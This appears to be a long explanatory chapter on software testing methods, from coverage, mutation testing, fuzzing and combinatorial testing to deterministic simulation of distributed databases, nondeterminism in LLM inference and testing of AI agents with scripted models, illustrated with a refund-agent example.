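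Researchers have also used mutants to test whether high coverage predicts fault finding. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes drew 31,000 test suites at random from the existing tests of five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants, but partly because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than statement coverage. The result may not hold exactly for real faults, which mutants only approximate, but it fits the refund example, where three tests with full coverage miss the most likely mistake. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs.

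### Letting a computer pick the inputs

Coverage and mutation scores help testers find the gaps in their tests, but someone still has to write the missing tests. In property-based testing, a tool generates most of the inputs. The tester describes what inputs look like and states a property that should hold for all of them, and the tool checks the property on hundreds of random inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell.

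For returns of several items, a good property to test is that returning them together gives the same total refund as returning them one by one. If the function wrongly applies the first item's delivery date to every item, the tool might discover this with a return of nine items, and the programmer would struggle to find the fault among nine prices and nine dates. So the tool shrinks the example by removing an item or lowering a number, keeping each change if the property still fails and undoing it otherwise. With prices in whole euros, it would end with a free item returned on day 0 and a €1 item returned on day 31. The refund is €1 if they are returned together and €0.50 if they are returned separately. If the tool removes either item, or changes day 31 to day 30, the totals agree again, so the programmer can see that the fault appears only when two items fall on different sides of a deadline.

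Shrinking a failing input depends on getting the same result each time. If the refund agent makes a mistake on a long complaint but not on a shortened one, the removed sentence may have caused the mistake, or the agent may have sampled different tokens. A shrinking tool for an agent has to try each candidate several times, which makes it slower and still leaves some doubt.

A fuzzer also generates inputs, but it usually checks only whether the program crashes or breaks a rule that its programmers wrote into the code. Purely random inputs rarely get deep into a program. If a program rejects every file that doesn't start with four particular bytes, a random file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski created in 2014, gets much further by using information about what the program did with each input. It starts with a few sample files and repeats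 a loop:

1. Take a file from the collection and change it at random.
2. Run the program on the changed file and record which branches it takes and roughly how often.
3. If the program did something new, add the file to the collection. Otherwise discard it.

When the program checks the four bytes one after another, a file with the right first byte takes a new branch. AFL keeps that file and varies it to find the second byte. For a very short file, this can take a few thousand tries, while guessing all four bytes at once could take billions. AFL uses coverage to choose what to try next, and methods that search for agent failures use feedback similarly.

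AFL found faults in SQLite even though its developers had long concentrated on full MC/DC coverage. Most were cases where a condition that the programmers thought was always true turned out to be false, but there were also crashes and a few wrong answers. The developers think the two kinds of testing conflict, because full coverage discourages programmers from adding checks for situations that should never arise. No test can trigger such a check, but leaving it out makes a fuzzer more likely to find an input that needed it. The developers now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing but have kept the full coverage, which they credit with letting them change the code without breaking something elsewhere. They think full coverage is probably not worth the effort for a typical application.

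The faults a fuzzer can find also depend on its oracle. A crash is easy to recognise, but a query that returns the wrong rows without an error is not. SQLite's developers single out the researcher Manuel Rigger, whose fuzzers have found many such wrong answers. Their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, improved on earlier ones in a different way, by changing the query and the database file at the same time, which exposed faults that occur only when an unusual query meets an unusual file.

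### Faults that need several conditions at once

Suppose the refund software has ten settings, such as the currency, the payment method and the type of customer, and each has four possible values. That makes 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Combinatorial testing aims to cover every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, and so on, instead of every combination of all ten.

A few dozen well-chosen tests are enough to cover all pairs of values for ten settings with four values each. The ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Every test gives a value to all ten settings and therefore covers 45 of the 720, so at least 16 tests are necessary. Mathematicians call a set of tests that covers all the combinations a covering array.

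Empirical evidence supports stopping at small combinations of factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and nearly all involve at most six. For example, a failure that occurs only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2 involves two factors. If no failure needs more than t factors, testing every combination of t factors is almost as good as testing everything.

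NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies behind this rule. They cover medical devices (using 15 years of recalls), a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The largest number of factors in any failure was between four and six, depending on the study. The researchers call this evidence "certainly not conclusive". In the collision-avoidance study, people had planted the errors. The evidence also has a bias that seems hard to remove. A failure that needs eight conditions at once is rare, so it is less likely to be recorded.

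Larger combinations also cost more. Any t settings with four values each have 4^t combinations, so covering all groups of four takes at least 256 tests, and all groups of six at least 4,096. For pairs, the careful design may not help at all. When Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked for deadlocks in a simulated computer network, random tests did better than the same number of pairwise tests. This is less strange than it sounds, since 30 random tests of the ten refund settings would cover about 86% of all pairs anyway, along with many larger combinations. (Concurrent programs have a similar measure, bug depth, which counts constraints on the order of events instead of settings.)

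### How much is left to find

A fuzzer can run forever, and a tester can't tell from a week without a crash how much remains undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a problem ecologists already know. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest has seen some species many times and others once, and wants to know how many species haven't been seen yet. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and a species is any kind of behaviour the tester can identify, such as the path an input takes through the code.

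The most useful estimate needs only two numbers. Let n be the number of inputs so far and f_1 the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about

U = f_1 / n

If 20 behaviours each appeared exactly once in 10,000 inputs, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. This is because 20 of the 10,000 inputs showed a behaviour that didn't appear among the other 9,999, and the next input is in nearly the same position as each of the 10,000 was relative to the rest. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate during their codebreaking work in the Second World War.

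Böhme ran AFL on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so U was about 7 in a million, or an expected new path roughly every minute and a half. Twelve hours later U had fallen to about 8 in ten million, or one new path every 15 minutes. AFL had found no crashes, and any input that crashed the program would be a new behaviour, so U is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme argues that testing can therefore show that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood, which grows as testing continues. He sees this as an answer to Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs.

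The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of generating each behaviour stays roughly the same during testing. AFL breaks this assumption because it builds on its own discoveries, though less and less as discoveries become rare.
- The same input always gives the same behaviour. For a program that varies, the tester has to count the random draws or the schedule as part of the input.
- The result applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate, with the frequencies at which it generates them. Customers may send very different ones.
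- The tester can recognise an error when it happens.

The first assumption caused visible errors in Böhme's own example. Ten minutes into one run, the tests covered 70.5% of the library's statements, and a related formula predicted 71.7% after another five minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had reached a new part of the code. Estimates of the total number of paths were also unreliable. One adds f_1²/(2f_2) to the number already found, where f_2 is the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, with 4,944 paths found and f_2 at 70, this gives a total of about 6,370. After a week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. Even so, the tester learned that it was worth continuing after 12 hours but hardly worth it after 24, which AFL alone doesn't report.

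### What could be covered in an agent

Agent testing has no comparable conventions. In August 2026, Huo and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Developers look for edge cases, sample trajectories, group similar requests or set an acceptable failure rate, and each project makes these choices for itself.

Part of an agent is ordinary code, though, and the usual measures apply to it. The code around the model, which developers call the harness, builds the context, interprets the model's replies, runs the tools and enforces permissions. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the tests of ten popular open-source agents, with special attention to the code that depends on the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in that code and took 41% of its branches, compared with 49% and 37%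 for the projects as a whole. Coverage of the code that handles model output is therefore not clearly worse than coverage of the rest, but both are far below that of SQLite's core.

Mutation scores, the percentage of planted faults that tests detect, averaged 33.6% for the same code, ranging from 3.6% for one research agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. The tests never reached 38% of the planted faults and ran another 26% without detecting them, so they missed roughly four in ten of the faults they reached.

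Xiong and colleagues think Kimi Code does well because its developers wrote reusable tools that produce realistic model replies and sequences of events. All ten projects replace the model with a stand-in during tests, but a single canned reply exercises only the normal path. To test what the refund agent's harness does when a payment times out after two successful look-ups, somebody has to construct that whole history. In a sample of 700 decisions in the code, tests covered both outcomes for 38% of those that handle tool calls, which have a fixed format, but only 14% of those that coordinate the agent's steps.

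The same researchers built a tool that writes tests for the uncovered parts of the harness. Its tests caught only 43 of 250 known past bugs, but the best general-purpose test generator caught 2. On current versions of the agents, the tool found 122 bugs, of which developers have confirmed 69. Writing tests for uncovered code evidently helps find bugs when so much of the harness is untested, even if coverage is a poor guide to the quality of a thorough suite.

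Other studies show where developers concentrate their testing of agents. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the unit tests (tests of small parts of a program) in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans, and only about 1% of tests involved the prompts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% and tests related to security or safety in 60.5%. Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks, in which text on a web page or in a file steers the agent away from what its user wants. These figures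 count the projects that have such tests and don't measure how good the tests are.

Developers have good reasons for this pattern. Tests of predictable parts need few resources and have clear results, and some teams may evaluate the model without recording it in a public repository. Hasan and colleagues call the pattern rational but incomplete. They imagine a home assistant that turns on the lights when somebody says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the model, it instead asks whether the user would like the lamp on. A test that uses a stand-in for the model would still pass, because the stand-in hasn't changed.

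Covering the model itself is harder, because a language model runs essentially the same code for every input. A single request can cover nearly every line while testing little of what the model has learned, which is in its numerical weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. This resembles branch coverage, except that a programmer writes a branch because two cases need different treatment, while a unit's activation may not separate any cases that matter. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects and looked less natural.

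Most current proposals concern the agent's behaviour instead. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of things such as patterns of tool use, trajectories, memory states and effects on the environment. *AgentAssay*, a technical report by a single independent author, Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, proposes five coverage measures, for tools, decision paths, states, boundaries and models. For the refund agent, these might show whether the tests have used every tool, led the agent to look things up and pay in different sequences, included customer orders in different states, tried boundary cases such as day 60, and run with more than one model. A tester can compute this coverage from recorded runs without paying for new ones.

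*AgentAssay* also extends mutation testing to agents, with changes to the prompt, the tools, the model or the context. For example, a tester could delete the sentence about day 60 from the refund policy and see whether any test fails. An agent may fail a test by chance, so killing a mutant means showing that the success rate has dropped. *AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 runs for each mutant, unless the tester can find ways to reduce the number. The paper's main results concern such reductions, and leave open whether test suites with higher coverage find more failures. For ordinary code, it took large experiments to show that coverage can be only weakly related to how many faults a suite finds.

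Combinatorial testing also offers a measure that is easy to apply. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some share of the possible pairs or triples of factor values, even if nobody designed it to. A tester could describe each refund conversation by factors such as the item's condition, the customer's mood and the number of earlier complaints, then look for pairs of values that never occur together. But the tester has to think of the factors first. In the military example of Richard and colleagues, two proposals looked alike until somebody noticed which unit each one moved. The studies behind NIST's rule also predate language-model agents, so testing combinations of up to six factors may not be enough for an agent.

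The species estimate requires the tester to define a species rather than list factors, and for agents the result depends heavily on that definition. If two trajectories count as the same only when their text is identical, nearly all of 1,000 conversations will be unique, and the estimated chance that the next one is new will stay close to 100% however long the tester continues. If a species is the set of tools the agent used, the estimate may soon fall below 1%. That estimate would not reflect the chance that an agent looks up the order, pays €40 and misquotes the policy to the customer, because that conversation uses the same tools as a correct one.

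## How runs are made repeatable

A tester who finds a failure usually wants to reproduce it with more logging or with one detail changed. This is easy with the refund function, because the same price and number of days always produce the same wrong amount. The replicated database and the support agent may well behave correctly on the next run. Engineers can make both repeatable, but it takes more work, and the result is less useful for the agent.

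### Tests that fail now and then

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Suppose a test of the database records a refund, waits one second and checks that all three replicas have it. Copying normally takes a few milliseconds, but on a busy test machine it may take more than a second. The test then fails even though the database works as designed.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues studied 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in open-source projects. Of those they could classify by cause, about 45% involved tests like this one, which don't wait properly for something to finish. Another 20% involved other concurrency problems, and 12% involved tests that depend on the order they run in, for instance because one test leaves behind a customer record that affects the next one's result.

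John Micco of Google reported in 2016 that about 1.5% of the company's test runs gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. Of the cases where a passing test began to fail, 84% involved a flaky test. Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry et al., 2025) analysed 10,000 test suite runs from 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests belonged to groups with shared failures. These failures were mostly caused by network problems or unstable external services.

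Engineers treat flaky tests as defects partly because they waste time. A programmer whose change seems to break a test has to look for a mistake that may not exist, and after enough false alarms people stop looking. The usual shortcut is to rerun a failed test and accept the change if the test then passes. But the variation may come from the program instead of the test, and then rerunning can hide a real bug. If the database pays a refund twice in one run out of 50, and the team reruns each failed test up to twice, all three attempts fail only once in 125,000 times.

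### One thread and one seed

A test with a badly chosen waiting time is easy to repair. A double refund that depends on a crash within a particular millisecond is much harder to investigate, because nobody can arrange the same crash on three real machines again. Deterministic simulation testing solves this by running the whole distributed system inside one ordinary program:

1. Run the code of all the machines in a single thread, so that only one machine acts at a time and the simulator controls which.
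2. Replace the clock, the network and the disks with simulated versions.
3. Draw every random choice, in the database as well as in the simulator, from one seed.
4. Use some of these choices to inject faults, such as crashes, lost messages and damaged disk blocks.
5. Check the required properties during the run, and print the seed if one of them fails.

The simulator keeps a list of coming events in order of simulated time. It takes the earliest event, sets the clock to its time and runs the code that handles it, which usually adds more events to the list. In the shop's database, the refund request might reach the first machine at 2 milliseconds, and the copy might reach the second machine at 5. The simulator has randomly scheduled a crash of the first machine at 6 milliseconds, just before it confirms. The next event is at 1,000 milliseconds, when the shop's server times out, so the clock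 jumps straight there. The server sends the request again, the second machine records it as a new refund, and the check for at most one refund per return fails. Anyone who starts the same program with the same seed gets the same delays, crash and double refund.

A simulated part can also behave in ways that are legal but uncommon. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (eatonphil, 2024) gives the example of a function that reads a file in pieces of up to 4,096 bytes. It copies all 4,096 bytes each time, even if the disk returned fewer, so the result can contain garbage. A test on a real disk may never reveal the bug, since most reads return the full 4,096 bytes. The simulated disk returns a random number of bytes for each request, which soon exposes the bug.

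The developers of FoundationDB, a database that Apple and Snowflake use in their cloud services, built their simulator before the database itself. Their paper *FoundationDB*, first published in 2021, describes how they wrote the database in their own extension of C++, which lets highly concurrent code run deterministically. The simulator runs the real database code and replaces only the layers beneath it. It draws a new cluster size, configuration, workload and set of faults for each run.

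To help produce rare events, the database code also has many places where the simulator can make an operation return an error when it would have succeeded, or delay one that is usually fast. To find out whether any runs reach a particular condition, such as a full buffer, a developer adds a line naming it and later checks how many runs met it. If none did, the developer adjusts the workload or the faults. SQLite's developers use similar lines to mark boundary cases.

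Some checks test properties of the data. One workload arranges records in a ring and keeps changing them in ways that preserve the ring, so a broken ring means two transactions interfered. To test recovery, the simulator breaks enough machines to stop the database, repairs them, and checks that the database eventually comes back.

FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports tens of thousands of simulations every night, and estimates the total at the equivalent of about a trillion hours of processor time. The estimate allows for faults being much more frequent in simulation than in reality, so it isn't a measurement of computing time. The database's record in use is stronger evidence for the testing. According to the 2021 paper, Apple's CloudKit service had run it for more than 500,000 disk-years without any data corruption. Good design must have contributed, and there is no version of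 FoundationDB built without this testing to compare it with. But the developers also say that when a bug first appeared in production, they almost always improved the simulator until it reproduced the bug before they began to debug.

### Looking inside the replicas, and going back in time

Simulation lets tests check internal state that an outside observer cannot see. If the third machine in the shop's cluster gets stuck, the other two still answer every request, so a test that only sends requests will find nothing wrong until another machine fails. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes checks on the internal state of each replica of a database for financial transactions. In one scenario, every replica has lost six of nine blocks of data, but the cluster still holds at least one intact copy of each block. The simulator verifies that each replica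 fetches the blocks it lacks, and that any block still missing at the end is missing from every replica. TigerBeetle's developers keep versions of some checks that need less computation in the live database, where a replica that has diverged from the primary shuts itself down.

Few existing systems can run in one thread without a rewrite. The company Antithesis avoids the rewrite by running unmodified software in a virtual machine whose controlling program, the hypervisor, is deterministic. Jane Street, a trading firm, used Antithesis on an internal messaging system that already had seven kinds of tests, including a simulated network and a fuzzer. The first run found two unknown bugs. A later one, from November 2025, shows how repeatability helps with diagnosis.

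A service crashed after receiving a block of zeros instead of data. Antithesis went back to several moments before the crash and continued from each with different random choices. The failure became very likely from about six seconds before the crash, and around that time the fault injector had killed another server. The engineers then rewound to one second before the crash and recorded the network traffic, which they hadn't done in the original run. The client had asked for data from position 313,425. The restarted server held nothing before position 315,567 and should have returned an error, but it sent an empty part of its memory. This could happen only when a client asked for older data after a restart and before the server's buffer had filled. The account comes from Jane Street, which has a financial interest in Antithesis because it went on to lead the company's next funding round,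 but the account is detailed enough to judge on its own.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulated disk fails only in the ways its programmer thought of. FoundationDB's developers traced several bugs to the operating system guaranteeing less than they had believed. Simulation could not have revealed these bugs, because the simulator was built on the same belief. The developers also couldn't simulate other people's software. Early versions of FoundationDB depended on Apache ZooKeeper, a coordination service, but after fault injection on real machines found two bugs in it around 2010, the developers wrote a replacement that they could simulate. The simulator also doesn't reliably find performance problems, such as work spread unevenly over the machines. A deterministic hypervisor covers more of the real software, but not external services such as a payment company's servers.

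A seed also stops being useful when the code changes. Suppose a programmer repairs the double refund by adding a randomly drawn number to each request. Every later draw in the run now gets a different value, so the crash may come at 9 milliseconds instead of 6. If the old seed passes, the programmer can't tell whether the repair worked or the dangerous crash didn't happen. eatonphil therefore recommends writing a test that explicitly sets up the same sequence of events.

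Choosing good random distributions may be the hardest problem. Will Wilson, who worked on FoundationDB and later co-founded Antithesis, told eatonphil that it is "terrifyingly easy" to build a simulator that seems to test a lot but explores very little. For instance, if the simulated machines crash every few milliseconds, the shop's database may never run long enough to process a refund.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

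Temperature is a setting that controls how often a language model's sampling routine picks less probable tokens. Setting it to 0 makes runs more repeatable by removing the random draw, so the routine always picks the most probable token. The same prompt often still produces different text across runs, because the computed probabilities vary slightly.

The variation starts with rounding, which can make the result of an addition depend on the order:

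(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

Floating-point addition rounds its results, so adding 0.1 to a large enough number leaves that number unchanged. The order of addition can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times, adds them in each order and gets 102 different totals.

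Thinking Machines Lab found that outputs vary in ordinary text generation because of batching. To use a graphics processor (GPU) fully, a server processes several users' requests together, and the routines that do the arithmetic (kernels) split their sums differently for different batch sizes. A common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, but the lab found that this does not happen in ordinary text generation. The same multiplication of two large matrices, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result each time.

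Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. If yours is the only request, the GPU has cores to spare, so two of them share the work. If there are four requests, each core adds up whole rows by itself:

alone: (a + b) + (c + d)

in a batch of four: ((a + b) + c) + d

The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests, arriving in the same way, gives the same outputs. But a tester sends only one of these requests and doesn't control the others. The other requests can affect the output of the tester's request, just as a schedule can affect the result in the replicated database.

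Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It sent the model the same request for text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

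Rounding errors rarely change a token, because the top candidate usually leads by a wide margin. But once one token differs, the model continues from different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched in sequence after it.

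### Paying for identical outputs

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because the GPU can no longer split up each computation in the fastest way. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement.

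Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach. Slowdowns were larger in later measurements. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74%. Both groups were promoting faster alternatives, so they had reason to look for bad cases. The loss also depends on the model and the load.

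The alternatives keep most of the fast kernels. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, then recompute the recent tokens in blocks of fixed size and go back if any token differs. For more than half of the requests, the method never had to go back. Zhao and colleagues pad each batch with dummy entries to a fixed size. In their example, producing the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with padding and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels.

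Fixing the batch does not always make runs repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of GPUs also change the outputs, especially for models that reason at length before answering. The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues therefore holds only when the hardware and software stay the same. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another source of differences, with requests sent one at a time. Servers often store intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This reuse changes the shape of the remaining computation, which may change the rounding. This matters for agents because an agent typically resends its whole history at every step.

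Temperature 0 isn't necessary for repeatability either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates the random draw, which a seed can fix, from numerical effects, which require suitable kernels and serving software to control. A tester who controls both can repeat a run at any temperature. To keep the draw the same when a request moves within a batch, Zhao and colleagues tie the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch.

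### Scripted models and scripted tools

A team that uses a provider's hosted model usually can't choose the kernels that run it. Even a repeatable model doesn't make the agent repeatable if a website or order database it uses has changed since the last run. Developers therefore often replace the model, the tools or both with stand-ins, called mocks.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services make agent runs repeatable. Their software records a trace of every model call, tool call and memory access in each turn of a conversation. A mock with the same interface as the real model returns responses written by the tester. The test then compares the trace with the expected steps.

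One of their tests checks an agent that helps drivers. The mock model greets the driver, asks for permission to examine the car, looks up the vehicle and the customer, and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the real model takes over. The test passes if the agent looks up the available appointments and books the right one with "install winter tires" as the reason. Without the mock, the conversation might not reach this point on every run.

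What such a test can reveal depends on which parts are real:

| Model | Tools | What the test checks | Does it repeat exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Scripted | The code around the model | Yes |
| Scripted | Real | That code and its connection to the tools | Only if the tools do |
| Real | Scripted | The model's choices in a chosen situation | Only with repeatable serving |
| Real | Real | The whole agent | Rarely |

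The combination in the first row suits tests of rare faults. For the refund agent, a tester can script a payment that goes through but whose confirmation times out, then a model reply that orders the payment again. The test checks that the harness sends the second order under the same payment number, so that the bank can recognise the repeat. This situation might take thousands of runs to appear with a network that seldom times out and a real model that pays again only one time in five.

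Kohl and colleagues write the replies by hand. A tester can also record them from a real run and replay them later. The recording contains the model's responses G_1, G_2, … and the tools' replies R_1, R_2, …, and the harness rebuilds the contexts C_2, C_3, … from them. If a later code change accidentally makes the harness drop the last tool reply, the new C_3 will differ from the original and the test will fail.

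The same dependence makes recordings go out of date. Each G_k is what one model produced after reading a particular C_k. If the shop extends full refunds to 40 days and puts the new policy in the prompt, C_1 changes, and every recorded response answers the old prompt. A replay for a customer on day 35 will still pay half, whatever the real model would do. If the tester edits the recording by hand to pay in full, the test will pass even if the real model overlooks the new sentence. After a change of model, the recorded responses still come from the old model, as with the home assistant whose test would pass after the update. The replay still checks the harness, but it can't show whether the change of prompt or model was an improvement.

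The tests of the drivers' agent reached 96% coverage of three files containing 136 statements in total. These statements are all ordinary code, and a scripted model could have produced the same figure. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found the causes of failures faster and could test more often, but did not measure either effect. They call for a larger study that compares development with and without such tests.

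Traces from real use may be the most valuable recordings. Kohl and colleagues suggest turning a customer's complaint into a test, using mocks to recreate the conversation that led to it. A tester could replay one of the refund agent's conversations up to the step before the agent misquoted the policy, then let the real model continue from there 50 times. Repeating this from earlier steps would show where the mistake became likely, much as Antithesis located the killed server. For example, the tester might find that the agent misquotes the policy in most continuations after it has skipped the search for the customer's earlier report, but rarely does otherwise.

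### The same run again, or a different one

Repeatability makes a failure much easier to explain, but a tester learns nothing about other runs by repeating one. Each seed covers one schedule and one set of faults, so FoundationDB's developers run tens of thousands of different seeds a night and go back to a particular seed only when it has produced a failure.

Exact repeatability can give false confidence in an agent. Suppose that for the customer with the broken parcel, the model assigns a probability of 50.1% to the token that leads to a full refund and 49.9% to the one that leads to half. At temperature 0 with batch-invariant kernels, the agent grants the full refund in every one of 1,000 runs. If another customer opens with "Hi" instead of "Hello", the half refund may become slightly more likely, and her test would then fail every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would have split the first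 customer's runs about evenly, and the tester would have seen how close the decision was.

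## Why random schedules and injected faults find bugs in distributed systems

Even FoundationDB's nightly simulations cover almost none of the possible schedules. If a program has n threads that take k steps in total, and any thread can take the next step, there are about n^k schedules. With four threads and 1,000 steps, that is about 10^602. If only one of these schedules triggered a bug, random testing would almost certainly miss it. In practice, random testing finds many bugs in concurrent programs and distributed databases, sometimes within seconds. It works because a typical bug depends on the order of only a few events, so a great many schedules trigger it.

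### Bug depth

Suppose the shop's server sends a refund request twice, and two threads of the database handle the copies at the same time. Each thread checks whether a refund is on record and records one if there is none. If both threads check before either records a refund, the customer gets two refunds, regardless of what else the database does in the meantime.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) defines the depth of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints enough to trigger it. A bug has depth 1 if it occurs whenever one thread reads a value before another thread has set it. The double refund has depth 2, as does a common kind of deadlock in which two threads each hold a lock that the other is waiting for.

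To look for bugs of depth d, their scheduler does the following in each run:

1. Give every thread a random priority.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. After each chosen step, move the thread that took it below all the threads that still have their original priority.

The tester doesn't need to know where the bug is or which constraints it involves. If the program has at most n threads and k steps, each run triggers a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

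1 / (n · k^(d−1))

The double refund shows where the two factors come from. Suppose thread B starts with the lowest priority, which happens with probability 1/n. Thread A then runs first and finds no refund on record. If this check is the one chosen step, which happens with probability 1/k, A's priority drops below B's. B then checks, finds no refund and records one. When A continues, it records a second refund.

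With four threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, the chance of finding the bug is at least 1 in 4,000 per run. The chance that N runs all miss it is at most (1 − 1/4,000)^N, which falls to 5% after about 12,000 runs. At ten runs a second, that takes 20 minutes. Finding a bug of depth 3 could take 12 million runs, or two weeks.

Flipping a coin at every step to choose which thread runs rarely lets one thread get far ahead of another. If a bug occurs only when thread A takes 20 steps before thread B takes its first, a fair coin produces this order about once in a million runs. Assigning random priorities to the two threads produces it in half of all runs.

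The guarantee describes the worst case, and the scheduler often does much better. Burckhardt and colleagues tested PBZIP2, a file compression program with a known depth-2 bug. The formula guarantees about a 0.01% chance of triggering the bug per run, but the scheduler triggered it in 70% of a million runs. A million runs under heavy load never triggered it, and neither did adding random pauses. For a bug in a task queue, the measured rate was only 0.2%, against a guaranteed 0.03%. The rates exceed the guarantee because a bug can often be triggered in more than one way. In the refund example, the scheduler could interrupt either A or B after its check, and in other programs the interruption can come at any of hundreds of steps.

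### Are real bugs shallow?

The formula is useful only if real bugs have a small depth. In *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, Thomson, Donaldson and Betts compared several schedulers on 49 programs with known bugs, limiting nearly every program to 100,000 schedules.

| Scheduler | How it explores schedules | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Random priorities, d = 3 | As described above | 48 |
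| Delay bounding | Tries those with the fewest departures from a fixed scheduling rule first | 45 |
| Random choice | Picks a random thread at every scheduling point | 43 |
| Preemption bounding | Tries those that interrupt running threads least often first | 38 |
| Depth-first search | Works through all schedules in a fixed order | 33 |

At least 44 of the bugs need no more than two preemptions (interruptions of a thread that could have continued), and one reportedly needs five. This supports the idea that most bugs are shallow, but the programs came largely from earlier studies of testing tools, so they favour bugs that people had already found. Many of the bugs were also easy to trigger. In 18 of the programs, random scheduling triggered the bug in at least half of its runs, although Thomson and colleagues had expected it to do badly.

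The comparison also provides little direct evidence about distributed systems. It excluded eight programs because they used network communication, multiple processes or other features that most of the tools couldn't control.

### Splitting a network at random

A distributed system can also fail because of a network partition, a fault that divides the machines into groups that can't reach each other. There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide n machines into two groups, which is 15 for five machines and about 6 × 10^29 for 100.

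In *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*, Majumdar and Niksic (2018) studied bugs that Kyle Kingsbury had found with Jepsen, his tool for testing distributed systems. Most needed only a few operations and one or two network partitions that separated particular machines. In the job scheduler Chronos, for example, a bug appeared when a partition separated the scheduling leader from the leader of a supporting database. A tester doesn't know in advance which machines will have these roles, but can try to separate every pair at least once.

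Random partitions do this surprisingly quickly. Let m be the number of goals (here, pairs to separate) and p the smallest chance that one random test meets a given goal. Then N independent tests miss a given goal with probability at most (1 − p)^N, and miss at least one of the m goals with probability at most m(1 − p)^N. To keep this below a chosen level ε, it is enough to have

N ≥ (ln m + ln(1/ε)) / p

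The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. A random division into two groups separates a given pair at least half the time, and for this case Majumdar and Niksic derive a slightly sharper formula:

N ≥ 2 log₂ n + log₂(1/ε) − 1

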